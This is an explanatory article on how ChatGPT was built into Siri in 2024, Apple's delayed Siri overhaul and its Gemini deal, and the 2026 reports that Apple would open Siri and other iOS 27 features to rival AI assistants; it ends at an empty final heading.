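# Apple's March 2026 plan to open Siri to rival AI assistants, and what it meant for ChatGPT

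## How ChatGPT came to be built into Siri, 2024

Siri, the voice and text assistant on Apple's iPhone, iPad and Mac, does everyday jobs such as setting an alarm, sending a message or looking up a fact. Since December 2024 it has also been able to pass questions to ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, and show the replies. For well over a year, no other company's chatbot was built into Siri this way. On 26 March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Apple planned to let rivals, including Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, connect to Siri in iOS 27, that year's new version of the iPhone's operating system. How much ChatGPT stood to lose depends on what Apple and OpenAI agreed in 2024 and on the integration they then built, which was more limited than "ChatGPT in the iPhone" suggests.

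ChatGPT and its competitors are chatbots, programs that answer requests in ordinary sentences. They run on large language models, software that has learned to produce text by training on large amounts of it. Apple Intelligence is Apple's own set of similar AI features. Apple (2024) said in June of that year that these would rewrite and summarise text, make pictures, pick out urgent notifications and help Siri understand language better. Many of the models run on the device. Requests that need more computing power go to Apple's servers through a system called Private Cloud Compute. Apple promised to keep no user data from these requests and to let independent experts inspect the code.

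### The announcement of June 2024

In late April 2024, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman (2024) reported in *Apple renews talks to integrate OpenAI's technology* that the two companies had reopened talks and begun discussing terms. Two weeks later, Gurman and Love (2024) reported in *Apple is finalizing a deal with OpenAI* that an agreement was nearly done, while Apple was still talking to Google about Gemini. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told the Washington Post in June that the company had considered "everything and everyone". According to AppleInsider, Cook said that part of OpenAI's appeal was its willingness not to track users' IP addresses (the numbers that identify a connection to the internet).

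The partnership became public on 10 June 2024 at Apple's annual Worldwide Developers Conference. According to Apple's transcript of the keynote, software chief Craig Federighi presented ChatGPT as a tool for tasks that need broad knowledge of the world or specialist expertise, while Apple Intelligence would handle the user's own mail, messages and photos. Tim Cook made the same distinction in an interview with the video reviewer MKBHD. 9to5Mac's *Tim Cook talks Apple Intelligence, ChatGPT, and … the Magic Mouse* reports him saying that outside "the domain of personal context", a user might want one of the large language models on the market.

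Siri's underlying model, the software that produces its own answers, remained Apple's in 2024. ChatGPT was an outside assistant, a separate service that users could reach through Siri. In a handoff, Siri passes a request to an outside assistant and shows the response. Google's Gemini later appears in both roles, as an underlying model and as an outside assistant.

OpenAI (2024) issued a statement the same day that matched Apple's in substance. The integration would run on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. It would be free and require no account, and people who already paid for ChatGPT could connect their accounts to use the paid features. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the deal as a way to make advanced AI accessible to everyone.

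Users waited six months for the ChatGPT integration, which Apple released on 11 December 2024 in iOS 18.2 and matching updates for the iPad and Mac (Apple, 2024). It required an iPhone 15 Pro or 15 Pro Max, an iPhone 16 model, an iPad with an A17 Pro or M1 chip or newer, or a Mac with an M1 or newer. The standard iPhone 15, then fifteen months old, did not qualify. The device and Siri also had to be set to one of seven national varieties of English. In the European Union, Apple Intelligence at first worked only on Macs, and Apple delayed it on the iPhone and iPad until April 2025.

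### One request, step by step

In Apple's keynote demonstration, a user tells Siri about some fresh salmon, lemons and tomatoes and asks for help planning a five-course meal. Programmer Simon Willison's *Thoughts on the WWDC 2024 keynote on Apple Intelligence* captures the sequence and notes how prominent the permission prompts were. Apple set out the rules behind the prompts in a privacy notice in the Settings app of the iOS 18.2 test version. 9to5Mac's *This is how Apple’s handling privacy with iOS 18.2’s ChatGPT integration* reproduces the notice in full.

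Apple shipped the ChatGPT integration turned off, so nothing could reach ChatGPT until the user turned it on. The switch was in Settings under "Apple Intelligence & Siri", and MacRumors' *Everything Your iPhone Can Do With ChatGPT* shows that the heading above it already read "Extensions", although ChatGPT was the only one in 2024. Bloomberg's 2026 report used the same word for a much larger system.

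When the switch is on, Siri's software checks whether a request explicitly asks for ChatGPT. If it does, as in "Ask ChatGPT to write a poem," the software sends it straight to OpenAI. Otherwise, as with the salmon request, the software estimates whether ChatGPT might have useful results. Apple's notice doesn't describe the test any more exactly. iPhone Life's *Use ChatGPT with Siri (iOS 18.2)* says that Siri turns to ChatGPT when a request is too complex for Siri, which is probably how it looked to most users.

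If the estimate favours ChatGPT, a prompt appears with two choices, to use ChatGPT or to search the web. When the user taps "Use ChatGPT", the request goes to OpenAI and the menu appears in Siri's own window, where the user can copy it or have Siri save it to the Notes app. The user never opens ChatGPT and doesn't need to have the app.

Cook had told MKBHD that "you'll make a conscious decision to do that every time" Siri sent a request to ChatGPT. But the shipped version had a second switch, "Confirm ChatGPT Requests", that let users turn the prompt off, after which Siri forwarded suitable requests without asking. Siri still asked permission before any file left the device, whatever the setting, according to OpenAI's *Apple Intelligence* help page. Users of Siri AI, the rebuilt Siri of iOS 27, can no longer turn confirmation off, according to OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*.

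Siri was one of several ways to use ChatGPT. Writing Tools, the text features available across Apple's apps and many others, gained a "Compose" option that sent ChatGPT a description and inserted the resulting text. Apple's example was an illustrated bedtime story for a six-year-old who loves butterflies and riddles. Users could attach a file or photo for ChatGPT to work from. When they asked about something on the screen, Siri offered to send a screenshot or, for a long document, the whole file. ChatGPT used Dall-E, OpenAI's image generator, for pictures requested through Siri. MacRumors judged the results generally better than those of Image Playground, Apple's own image tool.

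Users could reach ChatGPT through the camera only on the iPhone 16 line, which has a dedicated button called Camera Control. A long press opened "visual intelligence", which let the user point the phone at, for example, a complicated diagram in class notes and ask ChatGPT to explain it. The feature could also search Google for where to buy an object in view. Apple's new AI features therefore included Google's search engine from the beginning, but not its chatbot.

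### With and without a ChatGPT account

The privacy rules differed greatly depending on whether the user had linked a ChatGPT account. According to Apple's 2024 notice, if the user had not linked one, OpenAI received only the request and its attachments, with nothing tied to the user's Apple Account. Apple hid the IP address but passed on a general location so that OpenAI could prevent fraud and comply with the law. OpenAI could use the request only to answer it, and could not store the request or the reply or train its models on either.

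Later documents add some qualifications. The May 2025 version of Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* notice allows storage where the law requires it. Apple's current *iPhone User Guide* gives a longer list of the data sent to ChatGPT with a request, including the time zone, country, device type, language and the feature in use. If the user continues a conversation in the ChatGPT app or website, the protection ends and OpenAI's ordinary privacy policy applies, according to OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple’s integrations*.

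When users link a ChatGPT account, OpenAI's ordinary rules apply, so it may log their requests, attachments and session history and use them to improve its models. Users can switch off "Improve the model for everyone" or turn on Temporary Chat, which keeps conversations out of the history and the training data. Linking an account also gives them a saved history they can reopen in ChatGPT, and whatever models and features their plan includes. Users without an account had a daily allowance of GPT-4o. Once they used it up, they dropped to a basic mode until 24 hours had passed. MacRumors guessed that this mode ran on the smaller GPT-4o mini and noticed little difference in everyday use.

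For people who use ChatGPT through Siri without an account, Apple relies on its agreement with OpenAI to keep their IP addresses hidden and their requests from being stored, according to Axios' *What Apple's AI knows about you* (2024). This is a weaker safeguard than Private Cloud Compute, where outsiders can check the code on Apple's servers. Users have to trust that OpenAI keeps its word and that Apple would notice if it didn't. 9to5Mac liked how detailed the notice was but thought that integrations of this sort stretch Apple's own privacy practices.

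Apple also collected the number and approximate size of the requests Siri passed to ChatGPT, to run the service and prevent fraud. This was in addition to the information it gathers about any Siri request. It logged recordings and transcripts only if the user had opted in to helping improve Siri.

### Who paid whom

Neither company mentioned money on stage. Three days later, Gurman (2024), citing people briefed on the deal, reported in *Apple isn’t paying OpenAI to use ChatGPT* that Apple paid OpenAI nothing. These people said Apple believed that putting OpenAI's brand and technology on hundreds of millions of devices was worth at least as much as a cash payment. Neither side expected meaningful revenue at the outset. Both companies declined to comment, so these terms come from unnamed sources, not a published contract. They are consistent with Bloomberg's reporting two years later, which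 SiliconANGLE (2026) summarised as also describing a deal in which no money changed hands and Apple took a cut of new subscriptions.

OpenAI paid the running costs, while Apple got the feature for free. OpenAI rented the computing power for every answer from Microsoft, so its bill rose as people used ChatGPT more through Siri. A daily limit on use therefore made some commercial sense.

OpenAI was to make money from free users who upgraded to a paid subscription, starting at $20 a month. Apple added a way to subscribe in the Settings app in the second developer beta of iOS 18.2, according to Tom's Guide's *You can now upgrade to ChatGPT Plus directly in iOS*. MacRumors' *OpenAI Considering Legal Action Against Apple Over 'Strained' Siri Partnership* reported that Apple keeps a share of these sales, much like the commission it takes on digital purchases and subscriptions made through the App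 Store. Gurman had pointed out in June 2024 that subscriptions bought in the ChatGPT app already went through Apple's payment system, but he didn't say what percentage Apple kept. By May 2025, Apple's privacy notice also said that the company might record views and clicks on the upgrade screens.

OpenAI stated in a September 2026 court filing that it had expected a "halo effect" from Apple's promotion and brand, along with more subscriptions from Apple Intelligence users, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *关系是这样破裂的？* (2026). It also complained that the integration had performed far below expectations. This hope was not foolish in 2024, but it depended on several things outside OpenAI's control. People needed a recent device, had to find a feature that Apple shipped switched off, and had to reach the limits of the free version often enough to want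 more.

### The only chatbot, but by whose choice?

On the day Apple announced the ChatGPT integration, Federighi told the keynote audience, "We also intend to add support for other AI models in the future." *Craig Federighi says Apple hopes to add Google Gemini* (Miller, 2024) reports an interview he gave that afternoon. He said people might prefer one model for creative writing and another for coding, and that Apple wanted to "enable users ultimately to bring a model of their choice". He named Gemini as a possibility but said there was "nothing to announce right now". Cook also told the Washington Post that Apple was not tied to one provider forever.

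Bloomberg's Mark Gurman also reported that the OpenAI deal was not exclusive, that Apple had held talks with Anthropic, and that an agreement on Gemini should be in place before the end of 2024. Apple modeled this approach on Safari, its web browser, which lets users choose among search engines.

But no Gemini option arrived that year, and ChatGPT remained the only outside assistant in Siri. This sole integration doesn't establish contractual exclusivity, which would mean that Apple had made a binding promise to keep ChatGPT's rivals out. Apple may have made such a promise, or it may just not have added another assistant.

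ChatGPT was the only chatbot natively integrated into iOS 18.2, as JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit* notes. Elon Musk's companies challenged this arrangement in court in 2025. There is no comparable evidence from 2024 that the contract itself was exclusive, and Apple's lawyers later called the agreement "expressly not exclusive", as The Star's *Apple, OpenAI ask US judge to dismiss Musk's suit over competition claims* (2025) reports.

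In late 2024, Gurman wrote in a newsletter, quoted by 9to5Mac, that Apple would "probably give OpenAI a nice window of exclusivity", especially as it wasn't exactly paying for the technology, and that Gemini was therefore unlikely before 2025. He was predicting Apple's behavior, not reporting a term of the deal, and Apple may have promised OpenAI no such window.

The forecast was, if anything, too early. In October 2025, more than sixteen months after Federighi's remarks about Gemini, Cook told CNBC that Apple still intended "to integrate with more people over time", as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Tim Cook Says Next-Gen Siri Still on Pace for ‘Next Year’* (2025).

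## Apple's own Siri falls behind and Apple turns to Google, March 2025 to March 2026

ChatGPT was the only outside assistant in Siri throughout 2025, but Apple's bigger problem was Siri itself. In June 2024, Apple had promised a far more capable version that would run on its own models. By March 2026, it still hadn't released that version and had turned to Google for the underlying technology.

### What Apple had promised

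Apple described the missing abilities in the same June 2024 announcement that introduced the ChatGPT integration. Siri would use personal context, meaning information in the user's messages, emails and calendar, so a user could say "Play that podcast that Jamie recommended" without remembering whether Jamie had sent it by text or email. Siri would also use what was on the screen, so when a friend texted a new address, the user could tell Siri to add it to the friend's contact card. It would take hundreds of actions in and across apps, such as finding the photos from Saturday's barbecue and sending them to someone. Siri controls other apps through App Intents, a system in which developers describe the actions their apps can perform.

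One of Apple's examples was "When is Mom's flight landing?" Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025) explains how much the software has to get right to answer it. Siri already knew who "Mom" was, but it would now have to find her flight in the user's email or texts, recognise that the question was about her current trip and not one from 2019, and look up the flight's status. A mistake at any step could send someone to the airport three hours late, so the feature is of little use unless it is almost always right.

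### The delay of March 2025

On 7 March 2025 an Apple spokeswoman, Jacqueline Roy, told Daring Fireball that the more personalised Siri would take "longer than we thought". Apple now expected to deliver it "in the coming year".

Apple had missed several internal deadlines for these features, though it had never publicly announced a release date. It first planned them for iOS 18.4 in April 2025 and then for iOS 18.5 in May, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources in The Star's *Apple delays Siri upgrade indefinitely as AI concerns escalate* (2025). Engineers raced to fix the bugs but failed. Software chief Craig Federighi and other executives had tried the features themselves and warned colleagues that they didn't work properly or as advertised. Some people in the AI division thought Apple might have to rebuild the features from scratch.

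The delay was more embarrassing because Apple had been advertising the features on television for nearly six months and had sold the iPhone 16 as a phone designed for Apple Intelligence. Apple took down the video of one of these ads, according to Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* (2025). It later settled a class action over the advertising for $250 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is preparing to sue Apple over a partnership*.

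Siri chief Robby Walker told staff at an internal meeting that the delayed features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time, according to Bloomberg's account of the leaked meeting, quoted in Willison (2025), *Apple's Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*. Software can fall in that range even when it is fairly good at each part of a job. If a request takes three steps, and each independently succeeds 90% of the time, the whole request succeeds about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Walker thought the group could raise the percentages, and he said competitors might have released the features in that state or worse.

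Apple then put Mike Rockwell, who had led development of its Vision Pro headset, in charge of the Siri team. Tim Cook had "lost confidence" in the ability of the company's AI head, John Giannandrea, to deliver products, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Why Apple made changes to Siri leadership* (Nusca, 2025). Giannandrea stayed to oversee AI research, according to *Vision Pro Creator Taking Over Siri After Apple Intelligence Setbacks* (MacRumors, 2025).

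Reports that Cook had lost confidence in Giannandrea came from unnamed sources, but Apple itself announced on 1 December 2025 that Giannandrea was stepping down and would retire the following spring. The company hired Amar Subramanya, an AI researcher, as vice president of AI under Federighi. Subramanya took charge of Apple Foundation Models (the company's own AI models), machine-learning research and AI safety.

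### Federighi's explanation

Apple gave its technical reasons in June 2025, when Federighi spoke to two technology editors after the developer conference. He said that Apple had been working on two versions of Siri's architecture, the overall design of the software (Ulanoff, 2025, *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*).

Apple had the first version, V1, running internally before the June 2024 conference and used it for the demonstrations there. Federighi said Apple had "high confidence" that it could ship V1 by December 2024, or by spring 2025 at the latest. Engineers spent months making it work with more app intents and improving its search, but the results were never reliable enough. In the spring they gave up on releasing V1 and moved to V2, which Federighi called "a deeper end-to-end architecture".

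Federighi denied that Apple was starting over. He said V1 was "sort of half of the V2 architecture" and Apple was now extending the design across all of Siri. V2 was already running inside the company but wasn't good enough to release, and Apple wouldn't announce a date until it was. Apple confirmed that "in the coming year" meant 2026, according to Spoonauer (2025) in *Apple WWDC Interview*.

Federighi's account agrees with the leaks on the main point, that Apple had working software which failed too often, though he had an obvious interest in making the delay sound like high standards. He didn't explain exactly what held V1 back. Willison guessed that it is much harder to get reliable results from language models small enough to run on an iPhone. According to the Bloomberg report in The Star, people inside Apple feared that fixing Siri would take more powerful models on the device, which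 would run slowly on current and older hardware. A large model on a server would avoid this limit, and Apple was already asking other companies for one.

### The search for an outside model

Bloomberg reported at the end of June 2025 that Apple had talked to Anthropic and OpenAI about using their models in a new Siri. Apple had asked each company to train a version that could run on Apple's own servers for testing, according to the South China Morning Post's *Apple eyes AI boost with Anthropic or OpenAI*. Apple was still working on a competing in-house project, "LLM Siri", and hadn't made a final decision.

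After several rounds of testing, Apple concluded that Anthropic's technology suited Siri better than its own, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple might ditch internal AI efforts for Siri revamp* (2025), which summarises the same report. Adrian Perica, Apple's head of corporate development, led the talks with Anthropic. Some of the people who built Apple's models were upset that it might use an outside one, and felt that the company was making them scapegoats for its slow progress. They also had good offers elsewhere, since Meta and OpenAI were reportedly paying some researchers as much as $40 million a year.

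Apple seems to have ruled out Anthropic because of its price, although reports disagree about how much Anthropic wanted. In June 2025 Bloomberg reported that it wanted a multibillion-dollar annual fee that would rise sharply each year. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman later said, in a video clip quoted by the technology magazine Stuff, that Apple had been going to rebuild Siri around Claude, but that Anthropic wanted several billion dollars a year, with the price doubling annually for three years. A CNET article reproduced in APH Networks' *Apple to Reportedly Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* gives a lower figure of $1.5 billion a year, which it attributes to another Bloomberg report. None of these figures is official, and they may come from different stages of the talks.

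The difference affects how one judges Apple's choice. At $1.5 billion a year, Claude would have cost about 50% more than Gemini, for which Google reportedly accepted roughly $1 billion a year. If Anthropic's fee had instead started at $2 billion and doubled in each of the next two years, Apple would have paid $14 billion over three years, compared with about $3 billion for Gemini.

OpenAI reportedly chose not to supply the model, which left Google. *White Label Gemini on Private Cloud Compute* (Tsai, 2025) collects reactions to the news that Apple was choosing Gemini. One commentator thought Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT were so close in quality that Apple was simply taking the better offer. The same commentator thought Siri was at least two generations behind all of them. Google pays Apple more than $20 billion a year for search traffic from Safari, so a $1 billion fee for Gemini would return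 about 5% of that. Tsai doubted that a new model would be enough, because he thought Siri's main problem was slow and unreliable infrastructure.

### The agreement with Google

Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025) reported on 5 November that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year for a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters, the internal numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. Its sources were unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. Apple's existing cloud model had 150 billion parameters, an eighth as many, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New Siri Will Be Powered By Google Gemini* (2025). More parameters generally make a model more capable but also more expensive to run. Gemini keeps the cost down by using only a fraction of its parameters for each request.

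Gemini would summarise information and plan multi-step tasks, while Apple's own models handled other parts of Siri. Apple saw the arrangement as a stopgap while it developed a cloud model with 1 trillion parameters, which it hoped to have ready as soon as 2026.

MacRumors thought Apple was unlikely to publicise the arrangement, but Apple and Google confirmed it in a joint statement on 12 January 2026. The statement, published by Google (2026), announced a "multi-year collaboration" in which the next generation of Apple Foundation Models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". These models would help run future Apple Intelligence features, including a more personalised Siri "coming this year". Apple said it had chosen Google's technology after careful evaluation because it provided "the most capable foundation".

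Neither company mentioned a price or the size of the model, so the $1 billion figure still rests on Bloomberg's reporting, as its article *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) makes clear. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Financial Times report that the companies had structured the deal as a cloud-computing contract and not a licence. It also cites The Information's report that Apple would adapt Google's models itself and control how users interact with them.

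The companies were less clear about where the models would run. In January they said that Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, which then meant Apple's own servers. But they had also mentioned Google's "cloud technology", and Bloomberg reported that a later, more advanced version of Siri might run on Google's servers.

Apple settled the question in June 2026, when it presented Siri AI. It had extended Private Cloud Compute to Nvidia chips in Google's data centres for the most demanding tasks, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Everything else would run on the user's device or on Apple's own servers. Apple said it kept complete control of the software on Google's machines and that outside researchers would be able to inspect it. A few weeks earlier, The Information had reported, in a passage quoted by Tsai, that Apple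 was struggling to run Google's largest models on its own servers. Apple's post doesn't mention this.

### Two different jobs for Gemini

The January agreement, which headlines described as Gemini "powering" Siri, concerns Siri's underlying model. The plan that Bloomberg reported on 26 March 2026 would instead let users consult Gemini as an outside assistant, as they could already consult ChatGPT.

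When a user asks the new Siri, "When is Mom's flight landing?", an underlying model built with Google's technology interprets the question, finds the right email and composes the answer. The user sees only Siri and cannot choose the model. If the user instead says, "Ask Gemini to suggest a three-day trip to Lisbon," Siri would, under the March plan, pass the request to Google's chatbot, which the user had chosen to install and connect, and show the reply. A user who replaced Gemini with Claude could put the Lisbon question to Claude, but Siri would still use the same underlying model to answer the question about the flight.

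Gemini's two roles also differ in privacy. MacRumors reported in November 2025 that Google would not have access to Apple's data when Gemini served as Siri's underlying model. But if Siri handed a request off to Gemini, Google would have to receive the request to answer it.

Even calling Gemini the underlying model is a slight simplification. In June 2026 Subramanya said that Apple had trained its new models on proprietary data and "refined" them using the outputs of Google's most advanced Gemini models, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). People who talk to Siri are therefore not talking to the Gemini chatbot. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is known as distillation.

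ChatGPT had never been Siri's underlying model, and Apple continued to offer it as an outside assistant after the January agreement with Google, according to *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*. The agreement still threatened ChatGPT indirectly, because a more capable Siri would need to pass on fewer requests.

### New trouble in testing, February 2026

Apple had privately planned to release the new Siri in March 2026 as part of iOS 26.4. On 11 February Bloomberg reported that testing had uncovered new problems and that Apple was working to spread the features over later versions. Some features might be delayed until iOS 26.5 in May or even iOS 27 in September, according to The Star's *Apple’s latest attempt to launch the new Siri runs into snags* (2026).

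Siri sometimes failed to process requests properly or took too long, and it cut people off when they spoke too quickly. It also sent some requests to ChatGPT that it should have been able to answer itself, so Apple's replacement for its old Siri still relied on OpenAI. Apple's model platform already incorporated Gemini technology by then, which gives some support to Tsai's doubt that a better model would be enough.

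The features most at risk of delay were ones Apple had promised in 2024. Siri's use of personal data was especially likely to be delayed. Test versions of iOS 26.5 had a switch that let employees turn on a "preview" of it, which suggested that Apple might release the feature with a warning that it was unfinished. The most advanced voice commands for apps were also late. These would let a user ask Siri in one request to find a picture, edit it and send it to a contact. Early support for them didn't work reliably.

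Bloomberg suggested that Apple's strict privacy rules might be one reason the personal-data features were taking so long. At a staff meeting the week before, Federighi had said that the industry usually sent questions to a server that logged them and used them for training. Apple wanted to keep such data on the device or on servers that protected it. It also relied on licensed and synthetic data instead of data taken directly from its users.

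Apple was also testing a web search tool that summarised what it found and a way to generate images, neither of which was on the 2024 list. For iOS 27 it was developing a more ambitious Siri, code-named "Campo", that would work like a chatbot and use a more advanced Gemini model. This was quite a change from June 2025, when Federighi told Ulanoff that a chatbot "was never the goal".

All of this came from people who spoke anonymously because the plans were private, and Bloomberg called the situation "fluid". Apple declined to comment on the report but then told CNBC that the new Siri was "still on track to launch in 2026" (Cassinelli, *CNBC*). Apple's shares had just had their worst day since the previous April, and CNBC linked the fall in its headline to the reported delay and to scrutiny from the US Federal Trade Commission. 9to5Mac's *Apple says it is still on track to launch new Siri*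 points out that Apple didn't deny in its statement that the work was behind schedule. A release in May or September would still have been in 2026.

Apple also postponed a smart home display from March 2026 until later in the year because it depended on the delayed new Siri, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Apple Postpones Smart Home Display Launch as It Waits for New AI* (2026). The device had already missed its first launch date, in spring 2025, for the same reason.

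Apple released iOS 26.4 on 24 March. The update added support for voice-based chatbot apps in CarPlay, the system that shows iPhone apps on a car's screen, according to MacRumors' *New Siri Runs Into Problems, Features Could Be Pushed to iOS 26.5* (2026). It still lacked the more personalised Siri, which Apple didn't present until June, under the name Siri AI (Apple, 2026).

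## What Bloomberg reported on 26 March 2026, and the addition of 5 May

Two days after Apple released iOS 26.4 without the new Siri, Bloomberg's *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* (2026) cited unnamed people with knowledge of the matter who said that Apple would overhaul Siri in iOS 27 and let competing AI services connect to it, as ChatGPT already could. Bloomberg called the plan a major move to strengthen the iPhone as an AI platform, a device through which people use many companies' AI products. Apple had fallen behind in AI and was trying to catch up.

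Bloomberg's full story is available only to subscribers, but Reuters and the technology press summarised it within hours. By their accounts, AI apps from the App Store could connect to Siri on the iPhone, iPad and Mac, so ChatGPT would no longer be the only outside assistant in Siri. Users would switch each service on or off in Settings, and the connected chatbots would also work with a new Siri app.

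### From installing an app to asking a question

Apple called the system Extensions. Bloomberg quoted a message about it from test versions of the new operating systems, and 9to5Mac's *iOS 27* reproduces that message. It referred to "agents from installed apps" that would be able to connect to Siri, its new app and other functions of the device. An AI agent is usually a program that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, but the press described a simpler system in which the user sends a question to a chatbot and gets a reply.

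Before an iPhone owner could use Claude through Siri, Anthropic would have to update its Claude app, because Extensions would work only with apps whose developers had added support. The owner would then open the "Apple Intelligence & Siri" page in Settings. Apple planned to put the Extensions options there, with download links for chatbot apps, according to MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026). The menu would also lead to a new section of the App Store.

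After installing Claude, the owner would switch it on in the same menu, which would control the assistants that could work with Siri, according to iClarified's *Apple to Open Siri to Third-Party AI Assistants Like Gemini, Claude* (2026). The market research firm EMARKETER noted in *Apple rethinks AI strategy with multipartner Siri plan* that Apple was already testing this system.

Users would choose which service handled each request, according to Sriram's Reuters report, *Apple plans to open Siri to rival AI services, Bloomberg News reports*. They would have to name the assistant, much as they could already say "Ask ChatGPT", according to Tom's Guide's *Beyond ChatGPT*. For example, "Ask Claude to check this cover letter" would go to Claude, and the user could send the next question to Gemini if that app was also connected.

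Bloomberg's Mark Gurman added details about the Siri app in his 29 March newsletter, which MacRumors' *iOS 27 Rumored to Feature All-New Siri App With 'Extensions' Feature* (2026) summarises. The app would accept typed and spoken questions and keep past conversations, much like the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude apps. Apple also planned an "Ask Siri" button in its own apps and a "Write with Siri" button above the keyboard.

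Siri would therefore compete for questions with the assistants Apple let in. It would have an advantage because Apple's own models would remain the default, as AppleInsider pointed out. Gurman called the new App Store section "a marketplace of sorts for third-party AI integrations", and Apple would take a share of the revenue from AI subscriptions sold through the App Store.

### How this differed from the ChatGPT handoff

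In iOS 18.2, Siri offered to send a request to ChatGPT when its software determined that ChatGPT might be useful. ChatGPT was the only outside assistant, so Siri did not have to choose between several. If a user had connected ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, Siri would have to rank them or let the user choose. Tom's Guide's account suggests that the user would choose. This would be slightly more work for users, who would have to know which assistant is good at what, but Apple would not have to favour one company whenever Siri could not handle a request.

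The ChatGPT integration also worked for people who had never installed ChatGPT. Apple's message about Extensions refers to "installed apps", so users would probably need to install Claude and Gemini on the device. iDrop News' *iOS 27 May Let You Choose Your Own 'Siri Replacement'* instead assumed that other assistants would work the way ChatGPT did, with iOS 27 sending prompts straight to each company's servers. This would be more convenient, but it fits Apple's wording badly.

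Apple and OpenAI had negotiated their partnership, whereas Extensions would give every developer the same tools. Apple could then add assistants faster and without a separate agreement for each, according to Suresh (2026), in *Apple Reportedly Eyes An iPhone AI Platform*. Apple would also no longer have to rely on one chatbot company. Before it chose ChatGPT in 2024, its AI chief, John Giannandrea, reportedly questioned whether OpenAI would last and preferred a deal with Google, as iClarified noted.

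But the negotiated deal benefited users by letting Apple restrict what OpenAI could do with requests from people without a ChatGPT account, as Apple's privacy notice sets out. With an open system, Apple would have to impose such limits on every developer, perhaps through its App Store rules, or let each company's own privacy policy apply. iDrop News thought requests would probably be anonymous unless the user signed in, but this too was a guess based on how ChatGPT worked.

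### Which assistants, and what "exclusive" meant

Gemini and Claude are the only rivals that can be confidently traced to Bloomberg. Sriram at Reuters attributes both names to Bloomberg's report, and most other outlets use the same two as examples.

The longer lists are less certain. Tom's Guide mentioned Amazon's Alexa, Meta AI, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). It listed them only as AI apps already in the App Store, and said it wasn't clear whether all of them would qualify. iClarified named the same five and said it was unclear how quickly Apple's system would support them. The overlap suggests Bloomberg had mentioned them too, but neither outlet attributes the list to Bloomberg or describes any of the five as a planned addition.

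The reports also used "exclusive" loosely. Cult of Mac quoted Gurman as saying Apple was "dropping ChatGPT as the exclusive outside partner in Apple Intelligence and Siri". MacRumors wrote that OpenAI would lose its "exclusive partnership", and Gizmodo's *Apple’s Siri Isn’t Just Going to Use One Chatbot* went further, describing Apple as giving up "an exclusive deal".

Gurman had reported in 2024 that the deal was not exclusive, so his phrase makes most sense as a description of ChatGPT's position as the only outside assistant integrated with Siri, which the plan would end.

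ChatGPT's future in Siri was also unclear in March. AppleInsider thought Apple might stop offering ChatGPT directly, since the improved Siri could make it redundant. OpenAI would then have to offer ChatGPT through its app, on the same terms as other AI companies. Six weeks later, iDrop News took Gurman's next report to mean that ChatGPT would stay and that users could swap it for Gemini or Claude.

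### The report of 5 May: text and images

Bloomberg's next report, *Apple to Let Users Choose Rival AI Models Across iOS 27 Features* (2026), described a plan that went beyond Siri and would let users choose among outside AI models for "generating and editing text and images". Apple intended to release the change that autumn in iOS 27, iPadOS 27 and macOS 27. Bloomberg's sources again spoke anonymously because the plans were private.

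The features included Writing Tools and Image Playground. ChatGPT already worked in both, and was added to Image Playground in iOS 26. As with Siri, Apple would be opening features where ChatGPT had been the only outside assistant. Someone could, for example, have Claude rewrite an invitation and Gemini draw the picture for it without leaving Apple's tools.

9to5Mac's *iOS 27 will let you choose between Gemini, Claude, and more* (2026) identifies these wider uses as the new information. It also quotes a changed version of the Extensions message. The March version referred to "agents", while the new one told users they could "access generative AI capabilities from installed apps on demand" in Siri, Writing Tools and Image Playground.

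It is unclear how much this would have taken away from Apple's own models. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) reported that users could make an outside service the default for features like Writing Tools. In that case, every request to rewrite a paragraph might go to Claude. The phrase "on demand" suggests a smaller role, in which users call on Claude for a particular paragraph and Apple's models do the rest. Both could be true if users picked a preferred service once in Settings and then called on it when they wanted it. Either way, Apple would keep offering its own models, and the choice would not affect the Gemini technology underneath Siri.

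Apple had been testing the system internally with at least Google and Anthropic, according to *Apple to let users choose rival AI models across iOS 27 features* (2026), a Reuters story in Arab News. This made the plan more concrete than it had been in March, when Gemini and Claude might have been only examples. But the tests didn't mean that either company had agreed to release an integration, and both would still have to opt in by adding support to their App Store apps.

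Users would also be able to give different assistants different voices. Siri might answer a question about the weather in one voice and pass on Claude's recipe in another. This would help people notice when an answer came from another company. The distinction also mattered to Apple, which, according to iClarified's *Apple to Let Users Choose Rival AI Models Across Apple Intelligence* (2026), planned a disclaimer that it was not responsible for what outside models produced.

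The news was mostly bad for OpenAI. Quartz (2026) described the change as a possible setback for OpenAI, and noted Bloomberg's report that people had used ChatGPT in Apple's software less than either company expected. Relations were already tense, partly because OpenAI was hiring Apple engineers to work on its own devices. But the low use makes the loss of exclusivity look smaller, because being the only integrated assistant had brought OpenAI fewer users than it hoped.

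### How good was the evidence?

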